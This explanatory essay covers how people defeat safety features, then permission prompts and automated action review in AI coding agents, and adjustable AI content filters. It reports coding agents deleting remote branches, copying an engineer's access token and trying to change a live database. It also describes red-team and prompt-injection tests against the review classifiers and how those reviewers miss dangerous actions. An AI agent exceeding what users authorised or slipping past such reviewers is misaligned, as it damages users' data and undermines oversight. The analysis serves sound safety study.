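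About 45% of respondents said that workers frequently or permanently defeated movable guards such as doors, compared with 32% for fixed guards and 15% for devices such as light barriers. DGUV attributes the lower figure for light barriers and similar devices to their getting in the way less. Workers most often defeated guards while clearing faults (63% of respondents), setting up the machine (52%) or repairing it (51%). In all three tasks, workers may need to see the machine moving, which they can't do if the guard stops it.

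*Playing Dangerously with Fire* (Hofmann, 2022) concludes that workers usually defeat guards because the protective design doesn't suit the work. If a machine has no safe mode for clearing a jam, such as a slow one that runs with the door open, the worker must either defeat the guard or leave the jam, and more training would not change that. In DGUV's survey, 21% of respondents had seen the manufacturer's own staff defeat a guard during installation or servicing.

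Respondents who said superiors tolerated defeating guards estimated that it happened on 33% of machines, compared with 22.9% among other respondents. DGUV sees this as evidence that managers influence the practice, and it may well be right. But each respondent gave both answers, and a specialist who notices more defeated guards is also more likely to discover that a manager knew about them.

Most people who work at machines with defeated guards know the protection is missing, but few feel in greater danger, according to DGUV's *Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen* (2021). Experts attribute about a quarter of machine accidents to defeated guards. If that estimate is right, 27.2% of machines have defeated guards, and the machines are otherwise equally dangerous, then a machine with a defeated guard has roughly twice as many accidents as one without. Because accidents are rare, a worker could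 easily fail to notice that the rate had doubled. Permanently defeating a guard also endangers colleagues who don't know about it.

The German research led to a method for rating the incentive to defeat a guard before anyone uses the machine, and the international standard ISO 14119 contains a version of it. The designer lists every task, from setting up to cleaning, and checks whether a worker can do it in a permitted mode with the guard working. The designer also notes what the worker would gain by defeating the guard, such as speed, a better view or less physical effort. If a task is impossible with the guard in place, the incentive is strongest and the designer should change the machine. The method is close to estimating nc for each task, which would also suit software, because a feature can be unbearable in only one task.

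### What people believe about their own computers

Owners of the cars and smoke alarms could find the switches and batteries, but computer users may be wrong about whether protection is on. For *Out of the Loop*, Wash, Rader and colleagues (2014) interviewed 37 graduate students without technical training about Windows 7 updates, then compared the answers with the settings and logs on the students' laptops.

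By default, Windows downloaded updates and scheduled them for 3 a.m. If the user didn't install them earlier, Windows installed them then, or when the user next turned the computer on, and restarted the computer after a countdown that the user could postpone but not cancel.

Thirty-one of the laptops still had the default setting, which installs updates automatically. But 14 of their owners thought that Windows only told them about updates, and another four thought automatic updates were off. Two other students made the more dangerous mistake of believing that updates were on when they were off. The four students who had deliberately chosen to be notified first all understood their setting.

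Wash and colleagues also asked what the students wanted. Of the 35 who gave a clear answer, 14 had a computer that did what they intended, 12 had one that was safer than they intended, and 9 had one that was less safe. One student said he had changed the settings because updates slowed his computer "to a crawl", but the default was still on and Windows had installed every update.

He had tried to switch the feature off and failed, so inertia doesn't explain why it stayed on. A retention rate would still count him as a satisfied user. Wash and colleagues point out that clearer settings might therefore make some people less safe.

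The counts of twelve and nine don't show whether the overall effect would be good or bad, because the cases differ in seriousness. Six of the nine less-safe students meant to install updates promptly but left it to Windows, which caused a fairly short delay. The other three had almost no updates installed. At least three of the twelve wanted to turn updates off or postpone them indefinitely. In this small group, confusing settings may have protected about as many people from serious risk as they exposed to it.

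Forget, Pearman and colleagues (2016), in *Do or Do Not, There Is No Try*, followed computers for longer through Carnegie Mellon University's Security Behavior Observatory, whose volunteers let researchers monitor their home computers for a small monthly payment. The team observed 73 people over nine months, then interviewed 15 of them (median age 63) while inspecting their computers remotely.

Several owners had less protection than they thought. One woman and her husband believed a program called "Fix-it" was protecting her computer. It was a maintenance tool with no antivirus function, and somebody had removed it months earlier. Another woman relied on her daughter to install security software, but the researchers found none from an outside company. A third said Norton's antivirus checked her downloads, but its browser extension was off and her computer had three malicious programs.

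Forget and colleagues looked for security software from companies other than Microsoft, so a computer with none might still have had Microsoft's built-in protection. Their findings are better evidence of users' false beliefs than of how many computers had no antivirus. The volunteers had also agreed to monitoring, and people who agree to that may differ from other users. Inspecting cars at a dealer avoids this selection problem.

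Taking an active interest in security didn't reliably help. Two men had set Windows to ask before installing updates, because earlier updates had caused problems. One then installed updates regularly, and the other missed several important ones. A woman who said she knew little about computers left the automatic settings alone and had one of the cleanest machines. Forget and colleagues conclude that involvement helps only people who know what to do. Their 15 interviews can't show how common each pattern is.

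In *Betrayed By Updates*, Vaniea, Rader and Wash (2014) found through interviews that people often refused later updates after one had gone badly, even if the first had only changed a program's appearance and the later ones fixed security flaws. Forget and colleagues recommend separating security updates from feature changes, which would let users reject a new design without losing protection.

### When stated reasons match behaviour

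People's explanations are most convincing when a comparison of designs points to the same cause. Drivers complain about lane alerts and leave less intrusive ones on more often. Workers say that guards obstruct certain tasks, and specialists report that workers defeat the most obstructive guards most often. Missing smoke-alarm batteries and complaints about cooking smoke fit the same pattern, and this evidence is stronger because the alarms were assigned at random.

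The evidence on lost performance is weaker than the evidence on false alarms. Microsoft lists a slower computer among the reasons for missing antivirus, and machine guards do slow some work down. But none of these studies made the same protection faster for a random group and counted how many more people kept it, so slowness could be a real cause or just an easy thing to blame.

People's predictions of their own behaviour are less reliable. More than 60% of drivers in a survey cited by Cox and colleagues said they would keep an audible speed warning on if their car had one. In the 2023 count, the audible warning was on in only 14% of the cars that offered it.

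The drivers may have answered honestly. About 80% said they would accept a sound at 10 miles an hour over the limit, but only 30% would at one or two miles over. In the Mazda and Honda models whose factory settings were known to the researchers, the warnings came as soon as the car exceeded the limit. Defaults also mattered, though few people would name the factory setting as their reason for driving without a warning. The manual for one Mazda model shows that its speed warnings are off by default, and only 22% of Mazdas had the visual warning on. The share was 78% among Hondas, at least some of which have it on by default.

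People also have trouble reporting their own habits. Reeder and colleagues questioned more than 6,000 Chrome and Firefox users just after they had responded to a real browser warning, before they could forget why. The users gave many reasons, depending on the situation, and the researchers found no dominant problem such as habituation. This is consistent with Vance and colleagues' experiments on repetition, because browser users see far fewer warnings than the participants in those experiments and may not notice their own habits.

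Harbach, in *Websites Need Your Permission Too*, used the same method with 25,706 Chrome users who had just seen a website ask for access to something such as their location. Most gave a rational reason for their decision. People found the requests they did not allow more annoying, but this doesn't show that annoyance led them to refuse. They may have been annoyed because a site asked for something they didn't want to give.

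A user's stated reason can also be true but incomplete. In 2008, Beautement, Sasse and Wonham interviewed 17 employees of two large companies and proposed that each employee has a "compliance budget", a limited amount of effort they will put into their employer's security before they look for ways around the rules. An employee who has used up that effort on passwords and encrypted memory sticks may switch off the next feature that interrupts them. If asked why, they will probably blame that feature, and a researcher who studies only that feature will agree. Like Herley's shared pool of attention, the budget is shared across demands, which implies that an employer could improve compliance with one rule by dropping another.

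Surveys are weakest when they ask people whether protection is on and nobody checks. In a 2025 survey by the Family Online Safety Institute, about half of parents said they used parental controls on their children's tablets. Some of these parents may have set up a filter years ago that no longer works, and others may have given the answer that sounds responsible. Company records showed much lower use of Instagram's opt-in parental supervision, but that is a different feature. A researcher could check these answers by asking a random sample of the parents to open the settings during the interview, as Forget and colleagues did with home computers.

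## Permission settings in AI coding agents

AI coding agents log which permission settings people choose and how they answer each permission prompt. Their makers can therefore measure this behavior directly instead of relying on surveys, which record only what people say about their settings.

A coding agent asked to fix a bug might search the project's files, edit a few of them, run the tests, read the error messages and try again. It often has the same access as the user to files, passwords and company systems. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) cites developer surveys in which 31% of respondents used such agents in 2025 and 59% in April 2026, although the later survey was smaller.

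### Why agents ask before acting

A developer who checks only the finished code would miss some of what an agent does, such as running a command that deletes data or opening a file and exposing a password.

*How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes incidents from the internal records of Anthropic, the AI company that makes the coding agent Claude Code. In one, the agent misread an instruction and deleted branches (separate lines of work on a project) from a remote server. In others, it copied an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster and tried to change a live database. Anthropic calls this behaviour overeager because the agent was pursuing the user's goal but did more than the user intended. Agents can also misjudge what a command will affect, or follow malicious instructions hidden in a web page or file (prompt injection).

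By default, Claude Code originally asked users to approve every command and file change. Users who find this tiresome have several alternatives.

| Option | What the agent does | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Approving each action | Stops and waits before it runs a command or changes a file | Constant interruptions |
| Allow-rules | Runs commands that match a rule without asking | A broad rule can cover almost everything |
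| Bypass mode | Runs nearly everything without asking | Almost no protection |
| Sandbox | Works inside a closed-off part of the computer | Users must configure access for each new kind of task |
| Automated review | Submits actions to a classifier, which approves or blocks them | The classifier makes mistakes |

Users can combine permission settings. For example, Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, runs most commands in a sandbox and needs approval only for actions outside it. None of the options is fully satisfactory. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) compared 21 proposed permission systems with five commercial agents and found sizable gaps in usability, transparency and user control.

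Permission prompts are harder to tolerate than Chrome's phishing warnings because they appear before whole classes of actions, most of which are routine. In the model of one user and one setting, n is very large and few interruptions prevent harm.

### What the logs show

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how people's use of Claude Code changed with experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. A turn is the stretch of work between the user's message and the agent's next stop.

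These figures compare people at different levels of experience, and the most experienced may have been unusual from the start. The auto-approval data cover only users who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published the study five months later, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then had averaged about five a day. People who use an agent that much might have wanted fewer permission prompts on their first day too.

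Anthropic released more figures in August 2026, in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

| Measure | Share |
|---|---|
| Permission prompts that users approved | 97% |
| Plans that users rejected | 39% |
| Active command-line users who had written an allow-rule for commands | 49.5% |
| Users who had ever used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for commands | 62% |
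| Interactive sessions that started in bypass mode | 25% |

The share of users with an allow-rule was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Many of these rules are very broad. Anthropic gives figures of 5% for rules that allow any command and another 43% for rules that allow anything written in a common programming language, which it considers essentially equivalent. It is unclear whether these are percentages of all users or only of those with a rule, so either 48% or about 24% of command-line users had a rule that made most prompts pointless.

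The last two rows of the table measure different things. The 62% includes people who clicked "don't ask again" once for a harmless command. The 25% counts sessions, so a few heavy users could account for much of it. Some of those sessions may have been reasonably safe, because Anthropic recommends bypass mode for isolated environments, where the agent can't damage the user's own computer.

### Trust or fatigue

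People might stop reviewing an agent's actions because they have found it reliable, or because they are tired of answering permission requests. The difference matters most when something goes wrong, because a user who trusts the agent with routine work may still look closely at an alarming request, while a tired user will probably approve it with the rest.

Anthropic says the rise in auto-approval suggests "a steady accumulation of trust". It interprets the rise in interruptions as a sign that experienced users still watch the agent work and step in when necessary. It also acknowledges other explanations. New users start with prompts on, so some of the rise in auto-approval may come from people switching to a setting they already preferred. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks that need more correction.

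The interruptions are weak evidence of attention to safety. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). None of the five most common reasons was explicitly about a dangerous action. A turn without approval stops can also contain more work, which gives the user more to interrupt.

The 97% approval rate is equally weak evidence of fatigue. If 97 of every 100 prompts concern harmless commands, a perfect reviewer will approve those 97. Automated reviewers, which don't get tired, approve a similar share. *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* (Gomes and McPeak) reports that the reviewer in the code editor Cursor blocks about 4% of the actions it checks. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the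 one in Codex approves around 99%.

The 39% rejection rate for plans also doesn't show how many prompts a careful user would refuse. Someone may reject a safe plan because they prefer a different approach. But the rate does show that users object when the agent gives them something worth reading.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 107 software practitioners about how they handle permission requests from AI coding agents. Of these, 47.7% said they read the requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved them by default. A third had become less careful over time, but 76.6% looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. Trust also mattered, with 57% more willing to grant permission to a tool or vendor they trusted. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which would defeat the purpose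 of a faster tool.

In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 64% of 203 developers often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure was 61% among developers who carefully reviewed the agent's code, so carelessness alone does not explain the habit. Wu and colleagues found no sign that developers who gave their agents more freedom used more safeguards elsewhere, as would be expected if experienced users were replacing approval with another form of supervision. Developers who gave their agents more autonomy also scrutinized approval requests less, and only 20% of all respondents logged or audited what their agents did.

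Of the developers who were aware of a security or privacy problem with agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who were not. A difference remained after Wu and colleagues allowed for how often and how long people had used agents, which they needed to do because heavy users might both hear of more incidents and approve actions less carefully.

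The breadth of the allow-rules also suggests fatigue. Someone who trusted an agent to run tests would need a rule only for tests, while a rule covering a whole programming language makes sense mainly for someone who wants the prompts to stop. Trębacz and colleagues found similar rules among a sizable minority of users inside OpenAI, who presumably know the risks better than most. I would guess trust persuades people to delegate more, and fatigue then leads them to give up more protection than they need to.

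*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming users' files. In 80 of them, the user had auto-approval on, and in 31, the approval prompt had shown a command without making its effect clear. These reports can't be used to estimate how risky auto-approval is, because they leave out users whose files weren't harmed.

### Who notices a dangerous command

To test people's attention directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what they knew only as a coding study. The testers used Claude Code in a test environment and answered its permission prompts. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no harm because only the displayed text had changed.

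The testers refused the dangerous command 143 times, or 13.6% of the time. Anthropic's classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| **Tester refused** | 137 | 6 |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 |

If a human and the classifier had both reviewed every command and either could stop it, they would have caught 943, only six more than the classifier alone. In this setting, adding a human prompt to automated review would have caused much more friction and provided almost no extra protection.

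Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The decline looks like habituation, which the browser experiments also found. But 50 harmless prompts are also evidence that the next one will be harmless, so some of the decline could be reasonable learning. Testers who click quickly also reach their fiftieth prompt sooner, so unless the vendor chose at random when the dangerous command appeared, the testers who saw it late may have included a larger share of careless people.

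Testers missed about 83% of dangerous commands even before the prompts had mounted up, so fatigue can't explain most of the failure. Perhaps they couldn't interpret the commands or saw no reason to care. They were working in an environment built for the study and, like the role-players in Schechter and colleagues' banking task, had nothing of their own to lose. Developers working on their own projects would probably catch more than 13.6% of dangerous commands, but their rate would have to be several times higher to match the classifier.

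In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised a simulated day of 18 actions by an assistant that handled everyday tasks such as email and purchases. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for. People who approved each action separately blocked about 60% of these seven, and automated review blocked about 54%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

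Participants in Yan's study had an easier task than Anthropic's testers, who had to spot a single dangerous command among dozens of routine ones. In Yan's study, more than a third of the actions were excessive, and the prompts described them in everyday language. Real coding work is closer to Anthropic's test in that dangerous commands are rare. Human approval might still work well if agents seldom asked for it and explained the consequences clearly.

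Yan also let a third group write their own rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action. This group did worst, blocking about 40% of the excessive actions. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which only postponed the decision, and then approved most of the excessive actions when prompted. The rules reduced prompts from 18 to about 11, but they took time to set up, and the total time was not reliably lower.

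### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026, all from accounts that had agreed to share data. An AI model graded the harm in each session. The agent had done serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting records from a live database, in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automated review.

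Users chose their own mode, which makes the comparison between manual and automated review unreliable. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a collection of customer stories published by Anthropic, describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who uses automated review for most work but checks each action by hand on live systems. If many people do this, serious accidents will be more common in manual sessions even if the classifier prevents none.

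The percentages also apply only to flagged sessions. Suppose that Anthropic's systems flag 100 of every 100,000 manual sessions and 300 of every 100,000 sessions with automated review, which tend to run longer. About 6 manual sessions and 7 sessions with automated review would then involve serious harm, and the advantage of automated review would disappear. Anthropic would have to publish the share of sessions flagged in each mode to rule this out. A better test would randomly assign new users to a starting mode and count the harm in all their sessions.

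### How automated review works

Claude Code's automated review, called auto mode, usually lets the agent read files and edit those inside the project folder without a check, because such edits are easy to inspect and undo. Auto mode keeps narrow allow-rules but suspends broad ones until the user leaves it, because broad rules would let the most dangerous commands skip review. A user who had given up most of their protection with a broad rule therefore regains some of it without deleting the rule.

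The classifier judges the remaining actions. It receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of the files and web pages the agent has read. Anthropic left these out so that the agent can't argue for a bad decision and hidden instructions can't reach the classifier directly. But the classifier may then lack information it needs, such as who owns the files a command will delete.

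The classifier first runs a quick, deliberately strict check on an action. If that check flags the action, the classifier evaluates it again with step-by-step reasoning. Anthropic tested both stages before the wider release.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Overeager actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Quick check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The extra step reduces false alarms from 8.5% to 0.4% of harmless actions, but more than doubles the miss rate, to 17%. Anthropic gave up some protection to reduce friction, as Google did when it limited Chrome's HTTP warnings. The miss rate is based on only 52 real actions, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classed it as something the user had agreed to.

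When the classifier blocks something, the agent receives a reason and looks for a safer way to continue. Claude Code goes back to asking the user only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. Most false alarms therefore cause a short delay but don't require the user to make a decision. Vorwerck reports that the agent works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the old default.

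Outside firms have tested the classifier for Anthropic. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked it with synthetic examples designed to get past it. After Anthropic made improvements, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic had used some of these attacks to make the improvements, but the improved classifier also caught about half of the previously missed attacks in a set that Anthropic never received.

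Another firm, Trajectory Labs, tested prompt injection. None of 720 attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models in auto mode, and only 0.09% succeeded in bypass mode, so nearly all of the resistance came from the models themselves. Review made a bigger difference in Codex, where attacks on OpenAI's model succeeded 19% of the time with full access and 5.8% with automated review. OpenAI has since released a new version of its reviewer.

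### From an option to the default

Auto mode began as an opt-in preview. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, warned that the mode might slightly increase delays, cost and the use of tokens, the units of text used to measure AI usage. On 7 August 2026, Anthropic stopped charging subscribers on its Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans for the classifier. A week later, it began making auto mode the default for new sessions. People who had already chosen another default kept it, though Claude Code might ask them once whether they wanted to switch.

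According to Anthropic's current documentation, interactive terminal and VS Code sessions start in auto mode on every plan in recent versions. Some business accounts still pay for classifier requests, unless Anthropic's servers run the check as part of the main request.

Dropping the charge meant that users could no longer save money by turning protection off. The charge had created the opposite incentive to the fee that August and colleagues proposed for refusing updates. A Codex customer raised the same problem in a forum post titled *What triggers codex-auto-review, why is its usage so high*. The customer's dashboard showed 12,092 turns in a month, and they asked why the reviewer accounted for so many of them and whether they could disable it.

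Anthropic writes that auto mode, the new default, is a substantial improvement for people who had been skipping permissions, but "arguably a regression" for anyone who carefully approves every action. By Anthropic's figures, a user would have to catch more than 83% of overeager actions to be better off without auto mode. Few people in the company's experiment came close, but some developers who work on critical systems might.

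Claude Code also makes it easier to increase oversight than to reduce it. A user in auto mode can switch to manual approval with one keyboard shortcut. They can't switch to bypass mode unless they enabled it when they started the session, and the first time they do so they must accept a warning. If auto mode is unavailable, the session starts with manual approval. Some protection therefore tends to stay in place when users leave the settings alone or a technical failure occurs.

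### Cursor and OpenAI

Cursor and OpenAI also offer automated review, which both call Auto-review. Cursor has made it the default for new users, while existing users must turn it on. The reviewer can open files in the project before it decides, which helps when a command's safety depends on the contents of the program it runs.

Cursor's reviewer blocks about 4% of the actions it checks, and about 7% of chats include at least one interruption. Gomes and McPeak compare this with the roughly 40% of actions previously blocked for some business customers. These figures measure only friction, and a reviewer that approved everything would do better on them. Cursor also tested its reviewer on 6,122 labelled examples from its own developers' sessions and on invented dangerous cases, but Gomes and McPeak don't report what share of dangerous actions it missed.

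In figures published by OpenAI, Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the process with 10,000 actions inside the company. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox. The reviewer judged the other 720, approving 713 and refusing seven. After four of the refusals, the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user. With manual approval, users would have faced 720 prompts instead of three.

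In tests with synthetic cases, OpenAI's reviewer caught 90.3% of overeager actions and 99.3% of those caused by prompt injection. Comparing the 90.3% with the 83% implied by Anthropic's test would be unfair because Anthropic used real actions, which may be harder to judge. OpenAI also warns that people have misled its reviewer and that the reviewer does not guarantee security.

OpenAI's arrangement has the advantage that a mistaken approval affects only one action. OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation describes the feature as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". The sandbox's limits stay the same, and the classifier decides only the requests that a person would otherwise have answered.

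### Independent tests

The makers report much better results than outside researchers do. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code 128 tasks, such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files. Each task had a fixed list of things the agent was allowed to change. The researchers recorded what the agents tried to do and what the automated reviewers decided.

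| Agent | Forbidden actions approved | Permitted actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 13 of 24 (54%) | 19 of 52 (37%) |
| Codex | 78 of 84 (93%) | 12 of 116 (10%) |
| Qwen Code | 28 of 35 (80%) | 15 of 49 (31%) |

None of the reviewers blocked forbidden actions significantly more often than permitted ones. The samples are small, and the decisions were inconsistent. When Yang and colleagues resubmitted the same 24 Claude Code actions, the reviewer missed 10 one time and 16 another.

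Most of these failures came from missing information. In one task, a user asked the agent to delete old files for a range of tickets without saying whose files it could delete. The agent proposed deleting a colleague's files, and the reviewer approved. Of the 143 forbidden actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. When Yang and colleagues added the missing rule, the reviewers missed 8% to 26% of these actions and blocked only 2% to 3% of permitted ones. When the agents repeated the tasks with the rules stated from the start, they proposed no forbidden actions.

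Using a more powerful model as the reviewer didn't reliably help. Claude Code's misses fell from 10 to 1, but only because the stronger model refused to answer whenever a review reached the second stage, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. With the stronger model, Claude Code also blocked 134 of 224 permitted actions in another set of tasks, up from 23.

Automated review uses a classifier to check every request, whereas users may not read permission prompts. But the classifier lacks information that the user had in mind and didn't state. The study had no human reviewers, so it can't show whether human or automated review is worse. Users could provide much of the missing information by stating limits in their requests, but this takes effort, and people who wouldn't read prompts may not write limits either. Limits that a team writes once for every session seem more likely to last.

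Even a clear request can have effects that neither the user nor the classifier expects. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes two cases in which auto mode allowed exactly the command the user had asked for, but one command also overwrote source code and the other deleted three database tables. The paper's own system first ran each command in a sandbox and gave the reviewer a report of what had changed, which was enough for the reviewer to block both. In wider tests, the report added almost nothing to the typical approval time of about three seconds and raised the cost from 1.7 to 1.9 cents per task. The report would probably help human reviewers too, since they can't see these side effects in a prompt that shows only the command.

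### Whether users stay with automated review

Anthropic doesn't appear to have published the share of users who have kept auto mode since August 2026. Trębacz and colleagues report that in April, Auto-review mode accounted for most of the tokens used in Codex desktop inside OpenAI, and that its share was growing. But counting tokens gives heavy users more weight, and employees of the company that built the feature are unlikely to be typical users.

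The customers in Vorwerck's article have kept auto mode, and Anthropic presumably chose them for that reason. Garner Health made it the default for all 550 employees. At Gusto, about 10% of sessions since mid-May included at least one block, and an engineer there said the blocks he had seen made sense. That is encouraging, because users who find most blocks justified have less reason to leave auto mode.

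A single retention rate would be hard to interpret. Users who leave auto mode for manual approval may be increasing their protection, at least if they read the prompts, but those who leave for bypass mode give up nearly all of it. An engineer who switches to manual approval for an hour of sensitive work and then switches back is using the feature as Anthropic recommends. To measure whether the new default has worked, Anthropic would need to report how the share of sessions started in bypass mode has changed from 25%, and how many users have since moved to manual approval and to bypass mode.

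## Content filters that AI developers and users can adjust

Content filters limit what an AI model writes or draws, while permission settings limit what an AI agent does. Often, one person adjusts the filters and another sees the results. Google and Microsoft rent AI models to developers through an API, a connection that lets one program send requests to another. For example, a developer who builds a homework app on Google's Gemini models chooses the filter settings for every student who uses it.

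### Three layers

AI companies train their models to refuse some requests and to answer others with care. This trained behaviour can't be switched off, although a developer's instructions can change it somewhat.

Most AI suppliers add a filter, a separate classifier that scores the user's request and the model's answer and blocks either if its score is too high. Google's *Safety and content filters* describes Gemini's filters, which developers can adjust, as a barrier that doesn't directly influence how the model behaves.

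Suppliers also block some content regardless of the settings a customer chooses. Google's *Understand and configure safety settings* lists child sexual abuse material and sensitive personal data, such as national ID numbers, among the things Gemini always blocks.

Turning off the adjustable filter doesn't remove all protection, because the model may still refuse and the fixed blocks still apply. The filter is most useful when someone has prompted the model into producing a harmful answer, since it can still block the answer before it reaches the user.

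A filter is also blunter than the model. When Gemini's filter blocks an answer, it deletes the text and, unlike the reviewers in coding agents, gives the model no feedback. The app has to explain the missing answer to its user.

### From a score to a block

Gemini's main adjustable filters cover harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit material and dangerous content. Each filter estimates the probability that a text belongs to its category and converts that probability into one of four levels. The developer chooses which levels to block.

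| Setting | Negligible | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block most | Allowed | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Block some | Allowed | Allowed | Blocked | Blocked |
| Block few | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Blocked |
| Off | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

In an example from Google, the developer told Gemini 2.5 Flash to be as mean as possible and asked for five disrespectful things to say to the universe after stubbing a toe in the dark. The filter gave the answer a harassment probability of 0.716, which counts as medium, and blocked it because the example used the strictest setting. "Block some" would also have blocked the answer, but "Block few" would have let it through.

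This looks like a false alarm. Google defines harassment as abusive comments aimed at another individual, and the universe is not an individual. The same page repeats the request at the same setting in another programming language, and that answer scored 0.0003 and passed. Google may have run the two examples on different versions of the model, but the model also writes a new answer each time, and the filter scores the answer. A user can therefore be blocked once and succeed on the next attempt, which makes it hard to learn what triggers the filter.

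A high probability doesn't mean the harm would be serious. Google's *Safety settings* compares "The robot punched me" with "The robot slashed me up". The filter might rate the first sentence as more likely to be unsafe, although the second describes a worse injury. The version of the API described in *Safety settings* blocks text based on probability alone. Google's version for businesses also scores severity and by default blocks a text if either score reaches the chosen level. The insults to the universe had a severity of 0.308, also medium, so both methods would have treated them the same way.

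### Google's default and Microsoft's approval form

For Gemini 2.5 and later models, the adjustable filters are off unless the developer turns them on. Google attributes this default to "the model's inherent safety", but warns elsewhere that its models can still produce harmful responses, especially when someone explicitly asks for them.

Both statements can be true, and together they make a reasonable case for the default. Suppose a filter catches 90% of harmful answers and wrongly blocks 1% of harmless ones. If 1,000 of every 100,000 answers are harmful, it blocks 900 harmful answers and 990 harmless ones. If better training reduces the harmful answers to 10, the same filter blocks 9 harmful answers and about 1,000 harmless ones. The share of blocks that are false alarms rises from about half to 99%, although the filter is no worse. Whether stopping the nine harmful answers is worth a thousand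 false alarms depends on how harmful those nine are. These numbers are invented, and Google's documentation doesn't give the real ones, so a developer would have to measure them.

The documentation is also inconsistent. One list in *Safety and content filters* still marks blocking at medium and above as the default, apparently a leftover from older models. A developer who relied on that list would think the filter was on when it was off. Two of Wash and colleagues' students made the same mistake about Windows updates.

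Microsoft is stricter on Azure, its cloud service. According to a 2024 version of *How to configure content filters with Azure OpenAI Service*, the default setting blocked content of medium and high severity. Microsoft currently lets every customer change the severity threshold, but customers need approval to turn the filters partly or fully off. Only customers who have a Microsoft account team or belong to an eligible programme can apply.

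Customers thus need a certain relationship with Microsoft before it will consider their reasons. A small company that makes software for poison-control centres might have a good reason and no way to submit it. Customers who can apply may still be refused. In *Modified Content Filtering form rejected*, nonplasmic (2025) complained of constant problems with filters that were "too strict" and asked for help after Microsoft turned down a request to remove them. One complaint can't show how often this happens, and Microsoft doesn't appear to publish its approval rate.

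Image generators can have the same kind of setting. Google's Nano Banana image models are on its list of models with adjustable filters, so a developer can set a threshold for sexually explicit material. Because these are recent Gemini models, the filter is presumably off by default for them too. Turning it off doesn't mean the model will draw explicit pictures, and Google's rules on prohibited uses still apply.

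### Who holds each switch

| Protection | Who can loosen it | Whose answers it blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini's adjustable filters | The app's developer | The app's users |
| Gemini's fixed blocks | Google | Everyone |
| Azure's threshold | The app's developer | The app's users |
| Azure's filter as a whole | The developer, with Microsoft's approval | The app's users |
| ChatGPT's sensitive-content filter on an adult's account | The user | The same user |
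| The same filter on a teenager's account | A linked parent | The teenager |

Only the adult ChatGPT user both controls the filter and experiences its effects. In an app built on Gemini or Azure, the developer chooses the setting, and the app's users usually can't see it. The developer hears complaints about blocked answers but may never hear about a harmful one, and so has an incentive to choose a loose setting. Parents, by contrast, lean towards keeping the filter on.

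### ChatGPT's teen version

When OpenAI launched parental controls in September 2025, families had to opt in. According to OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025), a parent or teenager sent an invitation, and when the other accepted, their accounts were linked and the teenager's account gained content protections.

OpenAI has since tied the protections to age. In August 2026, it began automatically placing users in a teen version if they give an age from 13 to 17 or its system estimates that they are under 18 (*Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, 2026). Unlinking still alerts the parent but leaves the content filter locked, so it mainly frees the teenager from the parent's other settings, such as quiet hours when ChatGPT is unavailable.

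Age estimates can mistake adults for teens and teens for adults. According to Better Internet for Kids' April notes, *Meeting with OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI applies teen settings when it can't estimate someone's age well, though it had not yet introduced this in the EU at the time. An adult mistaken for a teen can prove their age, but this takes some effort and means giving up some privacy.

A teenager who signs up as an adult may escape the protections altogether. *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, published in October 2026 by the Youth AI Safety Institute, an arm of the non-profit Common Sense Media, reports that test accounts registered to adults never switched to the teen version over many days, even when the testers wrote that they were 13 and ChatGPT acknowledged it. OpenAI's system may detect real teenagers more often, because it also considers how long an account has existed and when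 its owner uses it, and a new test account provides little of this information. Still, giving a false birth date is easier than unlinking from a parent's account, and no parent is notified.

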